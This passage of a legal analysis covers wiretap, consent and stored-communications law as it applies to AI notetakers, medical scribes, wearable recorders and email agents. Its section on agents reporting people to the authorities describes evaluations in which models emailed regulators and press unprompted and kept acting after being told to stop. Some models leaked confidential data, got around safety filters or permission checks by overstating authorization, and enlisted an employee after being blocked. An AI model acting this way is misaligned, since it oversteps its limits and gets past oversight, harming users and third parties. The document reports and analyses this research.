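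SoundHound could answer that no company lists every supplier that handles its calls, and that callers would learn little from such a list. That is reasonable for a supplier that only stores or transcribes calls for the restaurant, because a court that treats the supplier as the restaurant's tool has no reason to require separate consent for it. The argument is weaker for a supplier that uses the calls for its own products, and naming that supplier would take one more sentence. Morrison Foerster advises notetaker companies to disclose how they will use recordings, including any use for training AI.

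### A visible bot and an invisible notetaker

Otter's notetaker joins a meeting as a participant, so others can see its name on the attendee list. Granola's software runs on the user's own computer and captures sound from the microphone and speakers. The complaint in *Chamberlain v. Granola*, filed in the Northern District of California on July 30, 2026, alleges that nobody else in the meeting can tell it's there. The plaintiffs say this is the main selling point and quote Granola's website: "Other people in the room won’t know it’s there."

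Granola can notify participants with a message in the meeting chat and a watermark on the user's video, but the complaint alleges that both are off by default. Granola says it doesn't record or save audio, and that customers are responsible for working out what notice or consent they need. Granola also allegedly uses anonymized meeting data to improve its models on some plans unless the customer opts out, which other participants can't do because they have no account.

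If the allegations are true, Granola can't argue that the people it transcribed had given implied consent. Barnes & Thornburg expects that a win for Otter would not necessarily have protected Granola, because a court could distinguish the two cases on this point alone. The federal claim may still fail, since the Granola user's consent is enough unless the crime-tort exception applies.

A visible bot is better than a hidden one, but its name in a list of participants doesn't prove that everyone consented to being recorded. Someone who dials in by telephone can't see the list, and someone sharing slides may not have it open. Participants can't tell from a name such as "Ana's assistant" that the assistant is transcribing, or that a vendor may train on the transcript. People who have encountered an ordinary meeting bot before can recognize it, but a general-purpose agent looks the same whether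 it is there only to check a date or to produce a full transcript.

### AI notes in the doctor's office

Consent is hardest to assume where people most expect privacy, such as a doctor's office. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, November 2026) reports on a proposed class action in Pittsburgh alleging that health-care providers' use of AI violates Pennsylvania's wiretapping law. The case involves Allegheny Health Network, its parent company Highmark Health, and Abridge, whose software drafts doctors' notes from the audio of appointments. In August 2025, Abridge (2025) announced the software's rollout across the 14-hospital network.

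Pennsylvania requires consent from everyone in the conversation, so the doctor's agreement isn't enough. Patients expect a doctor to take notes, and the hospitals may argue that the software only does this faster. But a patient who watches a doctor type has not agreed to let another company receive every word, including remarks the doctor would leave out of the file.

A patient suing Sharp HealthCare in San Diego says he learned he had been recorded only when he read his medical notes, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*. TechTarget reported a similar California suit, filed in April 2026 against Sutter Health and MemorialCare, which also used Abridge.

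The parent suing Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio says that nobody mentioned the software. The suit also alleges that Abridge used the conversations to improve its products and that the hospital failed to get proper consent for this (Van Alstin, 2026, *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*). The hospital strongly disputes the allegations. Ohio is a one-party state, so a clinician's consent would normally permit the recording. The alleged training therefore matters more there than in Pennsylvania.

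### Bystanders and the Apple Watch

A doctor can ask a patient for consent to record, but a wearable recorder may pick up people its owner never speaks to. Apple released a test version of two such recording features for its newest watches in November 2026. The table is based on Apple's published description.

| | Live Rewind | Siri Recap |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | The wearer double-presses the crown | The wearer turns it on, or sets a schedule by time or place |
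| What it produces | The last 15 seconds of nearby speech, word for word | Summaries of conversations through the day |
| What it keeps | Text that disappears about 30 seconds after the display dims, unless the wearer saves it or asks Siri about it | Summaries that the wearer can set to delete within seven days, except those they save |
| What people nearby notice | A chime, even in silent mode, and an animation on the watch | No signal |

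*Apple blocks under-18s from Apple Watch features that listen to conversations* (Rijo, 2026) describes Apple's safeguards for these features, which mostly protect the data after capture. Apple says it stores no audio and that nobody, including Apple, can listen to it. For Siri Recap, the watch sends encrypted sound to the wearer's iPhone, which turns it into text and condenses it to less than half its length. Apple's servers write the summary from the condensed text and, Apple says, keep nothing. The features don't identify speakers, although a summary may include names spoken aloud. Siri Recap is supposed to leave out financial data and similar details, and to favor conversations that include the wearer.

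Cox (2026) tested that last safeguard for the technology news site 404 Media in *With the New Apple Watch, Everyone Will Record What Everyone Says*, published in December 2026. He wore the watch through the Thanksgiving weekend and then to a café. Siri Recap summarized his chat with the barista, including how the barista had got a video game cheaply. While Cox sat typing in a corner, it also summarized the barista's talk with other customers about their holiday plans and the city where somebody's girlfriend's family lived. At other times it captured a therapy session of Cox's partner and parts of a phone call the partner took in another room. One reporter's weekend with test software can't show how often the safeguard fails, but it does show that it can fail in the situations where it matters most.

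Cox was part of the chat with the barista, so one-party consent would cover it. He wasn't part of the other conversations, and nobody in them had agreed to be recorded, so he would lack the required consent in a one-party state as well as in California. For those conversations, the wearer's best defense is that the speakers had no reasonable expectation of privacy.

The chime on Live Rewind can't establish consent either, because the law requires consent beforehand and the chime sounds after someone has captured the last 15 seconds of what people said.

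The Data Privacy Unit of New Hampshire's justice department is handling the state's review. In a statement to Cox, the unit expressed concern about technology that "may capture or retain audio" without people's knowledge or consent. Apple says it stores no audio, which addresses the concern about retention but not the one about capture. The Illinois attorney general's office invited affected consumers to file complaints. An official of the advocacy group Public Citizen also described the features to a gathering of about 80 state lawmakers and staff.

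### When talk in a café is private

Under both the Wiretap Act and section 632, whether the law protects a conversation in a café depends on what the speakers could reasonably expect. Two friends talking at normal volume beside an occupied table would probably lose under both laws. They have a much better claim if they speak quietly in an empty corner, particularly if the microphone picked up words that a person in the wearer's seat could not have made out. Cox noticed that his watch had caught details he had not consciously heard, but he might have made them out if he had been listening.

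The subject of the conversation can also strengthen a claim, as the caller's card details did in the ConverseNow case. But she was on the telephone, and a customer who reads out a card number across a crowded counter would have a weaker claim. Someone recorded in a therapy session behind a closed door would have about as strong a claim as possible.

Section 632 draws this line crudely, since a watch turns a remark into searchable text that a stranger who overheard it would usually forget. The California Supreme Court recognized a similar difference in *Sanders v. American Broadcasting Companies* (1999). A television reporter had taken a job with a telephone-psychic company and secretly filmed conversations with her coworkers. A jury found that one of them, Mark Sanders, could have expected colleagues to overhear him, which ended his claim under section 632. The court held that he could still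 sue for intrusion, because a person whom colleagues can overhear may still have some privacy against a hidden camera. People in a café might make the same argument about a watch, although they have less privacy in a public place than they would in a closed office.

A test based on expectations also protects people less as recorders spread. Cox writes that some people in the San Francisco Bay Area already assume that somebody is recording them. If most people came to assume this, a recording made without anyone's consent could become lawful because such recordings were common.

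### Announcements, opt-ins, signals and defaults

A spoken announcement at the start is the easiest protection, and it meets Washington's consent requirement if the recording includes it. People who join later miss it unless the agent repeats it. The announcement also works only if it accurately describes what happens to the recording, and an agent that selects its own transcription tool may lack information about that tool's terms.

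Asking each person to opt in gives the best evidence of consent. But it is slow, and one refusal ought to stop the recording for everyone, since an agent can't easily leave one voice out of a transcript. A patient or a junior employee may also click "yes" because refusing feels awkward. If other participants have sent their own agents, the software on both sides may approve the recording automatically, without any person considering it.

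A visible signal, such as a banner or a light, lasts for the whole conversation, so latecomers see it too. But it comes with no explanation, and people on the telephone or facing the other way can't see it. Morrison Foerster suggests letting any participant pause or remove the notetaker, which would give participants something closer to a choice.

Keeping recording off by default prevents many recordings that nobody wanted and makes responsibility clearer, because a person has to turn the feature on. It protects the user's choice but does little for anyone else. Siri Recap is off until the wearer enables it, but the barista had no say in that decision. An agent with permission to change settings could also switch recording on by itself, so the system needs to ensure that only a person can do so.

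A meeting agent should keep recording off until the deployer approves it, then announce aloud that it is transcribing, name the vendor and disclose any use of the recording for training. Neither step helps much with a watch recording in a café. Limiting the watch to its wearer's own conversations would help, if Apple could make that work reliably.

### Ana's Texas and California calls

Suppose that Ana's four calls outside California and Germany were all with clients in Texas. Those clients have little basis for suing her over the calls she attended, because Texas and federal law let a participant record. They have a better case against the vendor over the first call, if the vendor counts as an outsider, because "manage my meetings" is weak evidence that Ana had agreed to a transcript. Once she had read a transcript and let the agent continue, her consent would probably cover the vendor too,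 unless a court accepted that the vendor's training on the calls was a wrongful purpose.

Ana's consent does not substitute for that of the 25 Californians, and the agent did not give them adequate notice. A client who saw the agent's name in the participant list could have thought it was a scheduling assistant, as Ana did.

If the call she left early was one of the Texas calls, this difference between the states doesn't apply to the minutes after she left. As far as anyone knows, nobody still on the call had agreed to the transcription, so the Texans' claim that they never consented is as strong as the Californians' for that part of the call.

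## When an agent forwards messages or recordings

After recording, Ana's agent emailed a transcript to everyone on an invitation and sent a passage from it to a regulator. Someone who agrees to a recording hasn't necessarily agreed to having it shared. Federal law applies different rules depending on what an agent forwards. Copying email as it arrives can be an interception, while opening email already in a mailbox comes under the Stored Communications Act. Passing on a recording breaks the Wiretap Act only if someone made the recording unlawfully and the sender had reason to know it.

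### Copying email as it arrives

David Szymuszkiewicz worked for the Internal Revenue Service and worried about losing his job, because he had to travel to the homes of people who owed taxes and his license was suspended for drunk driving. A jury found that he had secretly set up a rule in his supervisor's Outlook program that forwarded him every message she received. The rule ran for three years. In *United States v. Szymuszkiewicz*, Chief Judge Easterbrook (2010) upheld his Wiretap Act conviction for the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago.

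Szymuszkiewicz argued that each message had reached the supervisor's inbox before the rule copied it, so he had intercepted nothing in transit and had violated, at most, the Stored Communications Act. But a log showed that a server in Kansas City had sent his copy in the same second that it received the original. Easterbrook added that the result would be the same if the supervisor's own computer had made the copies, since a delay of a second is "contemporaneous by any standard". Email travels in packets that take different routes and come together only at the end, so there is no single object to intercept in transit.

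In the opinion as first issued, *USA v. David Szymuszkiewicz* (2010), Easterbrook went further and wrote that the Act has no timing requirement. Under that reading, someone who learned the code to a neighbor's answering machine and played back old messages would be intercepting them. The Seventh Circuit deleted the passage less than three months later, in a November order, *United States v. Szymuszkiewicz* (2010). Plaintiffs have still cited the case as a rejection of the timing rule, but the court in *Owen v. Cigna* (2021) called that a misreading.

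The same appeals court returned to forwarding rules in a divorce case. Paula Epstein had accused her husband, Barry, of infidelity. His lawyer asked hers for every document supporting the accusation and received Barry's own emails with several women. The emails seemed to have been forwarded automatically from his accounts. Barry sued Paula and her lawyer. The trial judge dismissed the case because each copy reached Paula at least about three hours after the original.

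In *Barry Epstein v. Paula Epstein* (2016), Judge Sykes revived Barry's claim against Paula. She reasoned that an interception happens when a computer makes the copy, even if the copy reaches the spy hours later, and that nobody had yet established how Paula's alleged forwarding rule worked. Transmission of the emails Barry had sent ended only when the women he wrote to received them, and most of the time stamps didn't show when they did. Sykes did not decide whether the Wiretap Act requires contemporaneous copying, because Barry's allegations were enough either way.

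An agent can copy a user's email through a forwarding rule on the server, or it can check the mailbox every ten minutes and copy any new messages. Using the rule is probably interception, while checking the mailbox is probably access to stored messages. The distinction is arbitrary, since the agent ends up with the same emails either way.

It seldom matters when the mailbox is the user's own, because she is a party to every message in it and under federal law her consent is enough for the agent and its vendor. Szymuszkiewicz's supervisor had not consented. In California, the people who write to the user could still object if her vendor counts as an outsider that reads their messages in transit.

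The federal risk grows when an agent sends copies of messages or recordings somewhere its user didn't expect. Suppose the agent decides to create a searchable archive and forwards all her incoming mail to a storage company. Under the reasoning of *Watkins v. L.M. Berry*, her permission to manage the mailbox may not cover that, and the storage company might be unable to rely on her consent.

Connecting an agent to someone else's mailbox is riskier still. An assistant with access to an executive's email might connect an agent to it, but the assistant isn't a party to those messages. Szymuszkiewicz had received some of his supervisor's email legitimately because he occasionally served as acting manager, and he said he got the rest by mistake. Investigators found that he had moved her messages into a separate folder, which made a mistake hard to believe. A deployer who discovers that her agent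 has been copying a colleague's mail and then files the copies for later would create similar evidence against herself.

### Opening and sending stored messages

Under the Stored Communications Act, "whoever" intentionally accesses a communications service without authorization, or exceeds their authorization, commits an offense if they thereby obtain a message in electronic storage, alter it, or block someone's authorized access to it (U.S. Code, *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access*). An agent that deletes a colleague's email could therefore raise the same issue as one that reads it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Unlawful Access to Stored Communications*, the law protects messages before they reach the recipient and copies that remain after delivery. Courts have disagreed about whether it still protects an email that the recipient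 has opened and left on the server.

The service provider can authorize access. So can a user of the service, but only for a communication "of or intended for that user". Ana can therefore let her agent read what she has sent and received. She can't authorize it to read a coworker's messages, even if the coworker's password is in a file she has shared with the agent. The Ninth Circuit took the word "user" literally in *Konop*. It revived the pilot's claim under this Act because it was unclear whether the two colleagues who had let the airline use their names had ever used his website themselves.

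If the agent finds that password and opens the coworker's mailbox unasked, the plaintiff again has to identify a person who intended the access. A court could treat the agent as Ana's tool, as the Ninth Circuit did with Perplexity's shopping assistant, but a tool's owner doesn't intend everything the tool does. Ana's position would be much worse if she had told the agent to get the information "however you can".

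Once someone has lawfully obtained a message, this Act doesn't prohibit her from forwarding it. Its separate ban on disclosure applies only to companies that provide communication or remote computing services to the public. If an agent searches ten years of its user's email and sends an embarrassing message to a competitor, the ban doesn't apply, because neither the agent nor the user is such a provider. The user may still face serious trouble under a confidentiality agreement.

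A vendor that stores transcripts for customers could be a remote computing service, which must not "knowingly divulge" their contents without an exception such as the customer's consent. But for these services, the ban covers only material that the provider holds solely for storage or processing and has no authority to access for other services. A vendor whose terms let it use transcripts for its own products can therefore argue that the ban doesn't apply. That would be a perverse result, because customers would lose protection by giving the vendor more access.

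The vendor might also argue that it didn't "knowingly" divulge anything if an agent on its servers sent a transcript without any employee knowing. If an employee did know, the vendor would need the customer's consent, and a customer who never asked the agent to send anything arguably hasn't consented.

### Passing on a recording

The U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023), part of the Wiretap Act, bans disclosing or using the contents of an unlawful interception only if the person acts intentionally and has at least "reason to know" that the contents came from one. The U.S. Department of Justice tells prosecutors that it is enough if the person actually knew the source or if the source "can reasonably be foreseen".

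These offenses can apply to a deployer who is not to blame for the recording. Suppose she missed a meeting and never wanted a transcript of it, but finds one, realizes that nobody in the meeting agreed to it, and sends it to a colleague. She has intentionally disclosed the contents and had reason to know how they were obtained.

But the disclosure is an offense only if the interception itself violated the Act, which requires that some person intended it. Who intends an agent's recording is unsettled. If nobody intended this one, she can forward the transcript without committing this offense, however private the meeting was. A plaintiff would have to show that somebody else intercepted the call unlawfully, most plausibly a vendor that built its service to capture speech and had no participant's consent.

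Barry Epstein's case against the opposing lawyer shows two further limits. He accused the lawyer of disclosing the emails by handing them over to him. Sykes answered that disclosing something means making it known, and Barry had asked for the emails and already knew what they said. He also accused the lawyer of using them, but his complaint described only a plan to embarrass him, and the Act doesn't punish an unfulfilled plan. An agent that cancels a client's order after overhearing talk of money trouble has gone beyond a plan, though the offense would still require a person who intended that use.

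The Wiretap Act generally allows people to share a lawful recording. If Ana tapes her own call in Texas and plays it to a friend, she breaks neither the interception ban nor the disclosure ban, unless she made the tape to commit a crime or a tort. The federal disclosure ban depends on a violation of the federal Act, so it doesn't apply to a recording that was illegal only under California law. California's section 631, however, forbids people to use or communicate what they learned by violating that section. Contracts, professional duties and health privacy laws can also restrict the sharing of a recording that was legal to make.

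The Constitution also limits the disclosure ban. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected a radio host who had broadcast an illegally intercepted call about a teachers' pay dispute, because he had taken no part in the interception and the subject was of public concern. A journalist who receives a transcript from somebody's agent could rely on that decision, but a deployer or vendor responsible for the recording probably couldn't.

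### Agents that report people to the authorities

Anthropic's May 2025 system card, or testing report, for Claude Opus 4 describes an agent that reported its user's employer. In a simulation, the model managed information for a drug company. While answering a simple question, it found evidence that executives planned to hide from regulators 55 serious adverse events in a drug trial. Before the user could intervene, it emailed the Food and Drug Administration and the health department's inspector general, copying the Securities and Exchange Commission and ProPublica, a news outlet.

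The model's instructions told it to "act boldly in service of your values" and to follow its conscience. Anthropic saw the most extreme behavior when the user's wrongdoing was egregious and the model had both powerful tools and such instructions, but subtler instructions also led to milder versions. Among 414 test conversations, an automated classifier found 58 in which Claude Opus 4 took a surprising, high-impact action that nobody had directly prompted. The figures for three other Claude models were between 36 and 45. These counts include actions other than reporting, and many of the tests tried to provoke bad behavior, so they are weak evidence about ordinary use. Anthropic thought such interventions might be appropriate in principle but warned that they could misfire if the agent had incomplete or misleading information.

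Newer models still do this occasionally. Lynch and colleagues put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the simulated laptop of a startup founder who was concealing a $35,000 payment to himself. In one run, the model told the lawyer handling the company's closure what it had found. After the founder ordered it to stop taking actions, it warned investors not to rely on his figures. In another scenario, an AI company was publishing a misleading safety result, and the researchers ran 13 models 20 times each. Models sent confidential information outside the company without authorization in nine of the 260 runs. Claude Opus 4.7 accounted for three of the nine, and six models never did it.

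The scenarios differ too much from the 2025 tests to show whether models have improved, and Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for failures. The developers' published rules now discourage the behavior. OpenAI forbids its models from "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality", and gives whistleblowing as an example. Anthropic prefers that a model raise concerns or decline to continue.

Federal law lets communications providers report some of what they come across:

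| What the provider has | When it may disclose the contents | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| A message in transmission | It obtained them inadvertently and they appear to concern a crime | A law enforcement agency |
| A stored message | It obtained them inadvertently and they appear to concern a crime | A law enforcement agency |
| A stored message | It believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay | A governmental entity |

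These provisions will rarely cover a deployer's agent. They apply to providers that serve the public, and a consultant or drug company that uses an agent isn't one. An agent whose job is to read the mail doesn't come across its contents inadvertently. A regulator may not count as a law enforcement agency, and a news outlet doesn't. The emergency provision allows disclosure to more kinds of public body, but it requires someone to hold a good-faith belief, which is hard to show if no human knew about the report. It also requires a danger to life, which could include falsified safety data for a drug but not a founder's hidden payment.

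The deployer doesn't need these exceptions if the material is lawfully hers, because they relax bans that apply only to providers. She may use a lawful recording to report a client, subject to any promises she has made to the client. If the recording was unlawful, the exceptions don't help her, because they permit providers to disclose messages but don't excuse anyone for intercepting them.

Judge Posner, writing separately in Epstein's case, proposed a broader excuse. He argued that the Act shouldn't apply to wiretaps "intended, and reasonably likely, to obtain evidence of crime". Adultery was still a crime in Illinois, and he saw no reason to protect a husband who hid it. Neither side had raised the argument, and the Act contains no such exception. His proposal also depends on the wiretap's purpose, so it would not cover an agent that recorded everything and happened to capture a fraud.

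### Limiting what an agent can send

A list of approved recipients stops an agent from writing to a regulator or newspaper that is not on the list. It also stops the agent from answering a new client, which may be much of what the user wanted it for. The list does not prevent the agent from choosing the wrong approved recipient, as when the Echo in Portland sent a couple's conversation to one of their contacts.

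Asking the user to confirm each message catches both kinds of mistake if she reads the request, but someone who deployed an agent to save time may stop reading after dozens of requests. Confirmation also increases her legal risk, because she intentionally sends any message she approves. If the message contains a recording that she has reason to think is unlawful, her approval satisfies the disclosure offense's intent requirement. Confirmation is still better for everyone on the call, provided that the request names the recipients and makes clear that a recording is attached.

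A deployer can save effort by letting the agent send routine replies by itself and requiring confirmation only for recordings, transcripts and first messages to outsiders. She can also let the agent read a whole mailbox but only save drafts, although then nothing goes out while she is asleep. Turning off the automatic emailing of transcripts would have kept the Ontario hospital's patient details out of dozens of inboxes, but people who missed a meeting would have had to ask for the notes.

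These limits work better if the mail system enforces them than if they exist only in the agent's instructions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints. But in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs the company's monitoring checked, the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized.

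An agent that is blocked from sending information outside the company can still get a person to send it. In a simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to email outside auditors about the misleading safety result, and the system blocked the email. It then gave the evidence to a hesitant junior employee and helped her word a question that she posted to researchers at other companies. In a real case, she would be the person who disclosed the information, and she would risk her job and possibly legal liability.

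An agent that finds apparent wrongdoing should therefore have a named person inside the organization to tell. This helps little if that person is the wrongdoer, and a consultant working alone has nobody else to name. For a meeting assistant, this limitation seems acceptable because a false accusation sent to a regulator is very hard to take back, and a human who sees the evidence can still report it.

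### Ana's invitees and the regulator

Ana's agent needed no one else's permission to read her own inbox or open transcripts in her own account. Sending the transcript to clients who stayed until the end of the call probably disclosed nothing, because they already knew what it contained. Invitees who missed the call did learn something new. If it was a Texas call, federal law allows Ana to share the part she attended. That permission doesn't cover the minutes after she left if the vendor intercepted them unlawfully, but Ana can hardly have disclosed them intentionally, because she didn't choose to send the email. She would lose that defense if she read the transcript and then forwarded it herself. The same rules apply to the regulator's passage, depending on which part of the call it came from. The provider exceptions don't protect Ana. Her clients' best complaint about the report may be that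 she had promised to keep their business confidential.

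## Using an agent's recordings as evidence in court

A transcript that an agent made without being asked may later become evidence, for example if a regulator reads part of it or two clients remember a call differently. Anyone who wants to use it must obtain it lawfully, show that the rules against illegal recordings don't exclude it, and show that it is accurate. The rules on admissibility don't always match those on liability. California, for example, lets juries in criminal trials hear recordings that were a crime to make.

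### Getting recordings from a cloud company

Police who want the contents of a recording on a company's servers usually need a search warrant, which a judge grants only on evidence that the search will probably turn up proof of a crime. Under the Stored Communications Act, they can get a customer's name and billing details with a subpoena, a demand for information that doesn't require such evidence.

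The best-known dispute over such a warrant began in Bentonville, Arkansas, in November 2015, when Victor Collins died at the home of his friend James Bates. Prosecutors charged Bates with murder. Police found an Amazon Echo in Bates's kitchen and served Amazon with a warrant for 48 hours of recordings and transcripts. According to the digital-rights group EFF, Amazon handed over Bates's subscriber details and purchase history but refused to provide any recordings. The police then got a second warrant and extracted data from the Echo and one of Bates's two phones, but the other phone was encrypted.

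In February 2017 Amazon asked the court to cancel the first warrant. It argued that the First Amendment protects both what people ask Alexa and what Alexa answers, since the answers may include books, music or podcasts that the user requested. Amazon said the police should therefore have to show a compelling need for the recordings and a close enough connection to the crime. No judge ruled on this, because Bates agreed to release the recordings and the court canceled the hearing. The court's order covered recordings made on November 21 and 22, 2015, Courthouse News reported. In November 2017 prosecutors dropped the case, saying that the evidence supported more than one reasonable explanation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Arkansas Prosecutors Drop Murder Case That Hinged On Evidence From Amazon Echo* (2017).

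Amazon's argument would be weaker for an agent's transcript of a business call. A list of someone's requests to Alexa can reveal what they read and listen to, which courts have long been reluctant to expose, but a sales call seldom reveals this.

In New Hampshire, prosecutors accused Timothy Verrill of stabbing two women to death in January 2017 at a house with an Amazon Echo. Time reported that Judge Steven Houran ordered Amazon in November 2018 to immediately produce any recordings the device had made. The order covered January 27 to 29, according to UPI (2018), and Amazon said it would release nothing until it received an official legal demand.

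In both cases the police were partly guessing that a recording existed, because an Echo doesn't record continuously. With an agent that transcribes every meeting, they can be much more confident. The agent may also hold months of conversations with people who have nothing to do with the crime, so a judge's limits on dates and participants matter more than they did for an Echo.

The Stored Communications Act has no exception for civil subpoenas, so courts generally refuse to make a cloud company give civil litigants the contents of a customer's messages. Litigants usually demand them from the customer instead. Someone recorded on another person's account may struggle to get a copy of the recording. Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?* describes a legal dispute that began when a patient, Gail Renee Raphael, sought the recording of a telehealth visit in March 2026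 at which an automated medical scribe was listening.

### When an agent reports to the police

The police don't need a warrant for evidence that a private person brings them unasked, because the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches restricts only the government. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), employees of a delivery company opened a damaged package, found white powder and called federal agents. The Supreme Court held that the employees' search didn't violate the Fourth Amendment and that the agents could look at what the employees had found.

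An AI agent that emails the police about a suspected fraud, without any official having asked, resembles a private employee who does the same. Its search counts as the government's if the agent was working for the government. To decide this, courts commonly consider whether officials knew about and accepted the search, and whether the private searcher meant to help the police or had purposes of their own. In *United States v. Walther* (1981), an airline employee opened a piece of luggage because he suspected it contained drugs and expected a reward. The Ninth Circuit treated the search as the government's because the drug agency had encouraged him and had paid him for earlier tips.

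The second factor is hard to apply to software. An agent that reports a crime expects no reward, and whether it "meant" to help the police is as uncertain as whether it meant to record. Courts would do better to focus on the people involved. If detectives ask a company to leave its meeting agent running in a suspect's calls, the recording is the government's search, whatever the agent was built to do. The same could be true if a law required developers to make their agents report crimes. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to private railroads' drug tests because federal rules had strongly encouraged the testing.

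The police could also exceed the limits of a private search without realizing it. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software matched a user's email attachments with known images of child abuse and reported them automatically. An investigator opened the attachments without a warrant. The Ninth Circuit held that the investigator had gone further than Google's private search, because nobody at Google had looked at the files. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee, had reached the opposite result in *United States v. Miller* (2020), reasoning that such a match is almost certain to be right.

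Suppose an agent sends the police a three-line summary and attaches a 40-minute recording that no person has played. Officers can read the summary, but under *Wilson* the safest course is to use it to apply for a warrant before playing the recording. *Miller* may not justify playing it without a warrant, since an agent's summary is far less reliable than an exact match between two files. A judge reviewing the application may still question how much weight to give a machine's unprompted accusation.

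### The federal exclusion rule

Section 2515 of the Wiretap Act bars unlawfully intercepted conversations, and any evidence "derived therefrom", from state and federal trials, hearings and regulatory proceedings. If an illegal transcript leads investigators to false invoices, for example, the invoices may be excluded too.

The section protects only wire and oral communications. If an agent unlawfully captures a video meeting, a court may have to exclude what people said but not what they typed in the chat. Congress added electronic communications to most of the Act in 1986 but not to this section. The distinction makes little sense when speech and chat messages appear in the same transcript.

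Only an "aggrieved person", someone who was on the call or whom the interception targeted, can ask a court to exclude the recording. If an agent records two managers discussing an absent colleague's fraud, the colleague usually can't keep the recording out, even though it may harm him the most.

Section 2515 also excludes a conversation only if disclosing it would violate the Act. Like the disclosure ban, it therefore doesn't cover a call that an agent recorded without anyone intending it to. The people on that call are worse off in court than if someone had bugged them on purpose. Congress probably didn't intend this result, since in 1968 it had no reason to think about recordings that no human made.

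Read literally, the section would even stop prosecutors from playing an illegal tape at the trial of the person who made it. The Department of Justice's *Use of the Contents of Illegally Intercepted Communications Against the Interceptor* acknowledges that the text has no exception for this, but argues from the Act's legislative history that Congress meant to allow it.

### Illegal recordings by private people

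Federal appeals courts disagree about whether prosecutors may use an illegal recording if the government had no part in making it. The Sixth Circuit allowed it in *United States v. Murdock* (1995), the source of the clean-hands exception. Harold Murdock's wife had secretly taped his calls on an extension at their business. The tape reached a prosecutor and a newspaper, whose article about a bribery scheme set off a federal investigation. A grand jury indicted Murdock for failing to report a $90,000 bribe as income.

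The First, Third and Ninth Circuits have refused to read this exception into the Act. In *United States v. Vest* (1987), the government conceded that section 2515, read literally, excludes such recordings, but argued that excluding them would defeat the policy of the law as a whole. The First Circuit rejected that argument and followed the text.

A recent murder-for-hire case has tested the exception. On a FaceTime call, Ashley Grayson indicated that she wanted a woman named Harwell killed as soon as possible, while the other caller, Johnson, secretly recorded her with someone else's phone (Sixth Circuit, *Petition Appendix*, 2026). Because Johnson took part in the call, the recording could violate the federal Act only under the crime-tort exception. *Sixth Circuit Questions Precedent Under the Federal Wiretap Act* (Illich, 2025) reports that the Sixth Circuit held that *Murdock* allowed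 the recording even if it was unlawful, and declined to have all its judges reconsider that precedent.

Grayson took the dispute to the Supreme Court. Sauer, Duva and Ellickson (2026), writing for the government, framed the issue as whether the Act contains an exception for "any party uninvolved in the illegal activity" that produced the recording. The Tennessee Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (2026) supported Grayson, arguing that the exception undermines the Act's privacy protections and that the Court should act now because technology is making unlawful interception more common.

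The text favors Grayson, because Congress wrote that "no part" of an unlawful interception may come in and listed no exception for innocent recipients. Such an exception would also weaken deterrence. A police force that can use whatever agents send it has a reason to welcome reports from agents that listen illegally, and vendors have one less reason to prevent illegal listening. The case for the exception is that excluding evidence is meant to discourage illegal recording, but a jealous spouse doesn't think about the rules of evidence, so exclusion loses a conviction without deterring anyone. That reasoning seems even stronger for an agent, which no court can discourage by throwing out its transcript, but exclusion can still influence the people behind the software.

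### California and Washington

Section 632(d) of California's Penal Code makes an illegal recording of a confidential conversation inadmissible "in any judicial, administrative, legislative, or other proceeding". Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye wrote in *People v. Guzman* (2019) that this rule no longer applies to criminal trials. In that case, a girl told her mother that Alejandro Guzman had molested her. The mother telephoned Guzman's niece and secretly recorded the call. The niece said on the call that she believed the girl, but she testified for the defense at trial, and the prosecution used the recording to contradict her.

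In 1982, California voters amended the state constitution so that "relevant evidence shall not be excluded in any criminal proceeding", with a few exceptions that didn't include section 632(d). According to the ballot materials, the change would affect evidence from unlawful eavesdropping. The legislature could restore the old rule by a two-thirds vote, and it had since amended section 632 several times by that margin. Cantil-Sakauye held that those amendments didn't restore the rule, because they dealt with other matters and merely repeated the old wording.

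Guzman proposed letting Esperanza testify from memory and leaving out the recording. The court refused, because the recording was relevant evidence in its own right. Federal law didn't give Guzman grounds to exclude it either, because Esperanza had consented as a participant, she wasn't working for the government, and Guzman hadn't been on the call.

Section 632(d) still bars illegal recordings from evidence in civil cases, except as proof in a suit over the recording itself. A deployer who sues a California client for unpaid fees can't use a transcript made in violation of section 632, but the client can use it in a suit against the deployer over the recording.

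Washington is much stricter. Illegally obtained recordings are inadmissible there "for any purpose at trial", and the state's highest court has applied its statute to an accidental recording.

| | Criminal trials | Civil trials | Recordings nobody intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal section 2515 | Excludes illegal recordings, but the Sixth Circuit allows them if the government wasn't involved | Excludes them | Not excluded, because there is no violation |
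| California section 632(d) | No longer excludes them | Excludes them, except to prove the violation | Not excluded, because section 632 requires intent |
| Washington | Excludes them | Excludes them | Excluded, if they contain a private conversation and no exception applies |

California and Washington courts must also apply section 2515, so a recording made in violation of federal law can be inadmissible at a California criminal trial despite *Guzman*.

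### Two telephones that nobody meant to use

One night in June 2013, John Garrett Smith attacked his wife, Sheryl, at their home in Washington. He had called his misplaced cell phone from the cordless landline to find it, and because he left the line open, his voicemail recorded the assault. In the recording, Sheryl screams and tells him to get away, and he answers, "No way. I will kill you." Sheryl's daughter later found the message and played it for the police.

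The trial judge in *State v. Smith* admitted a recording because nobody had been trying to record anything. When the Washington Supreme Court decided the case in 2017, Justice Madsen disagreed with that reason. She wrote that the statute doesn't require any state of mind, so it covers even an inadvertent recording of a private conversation. The state had warned that this reading would make criminals of people who dial a number by accident.

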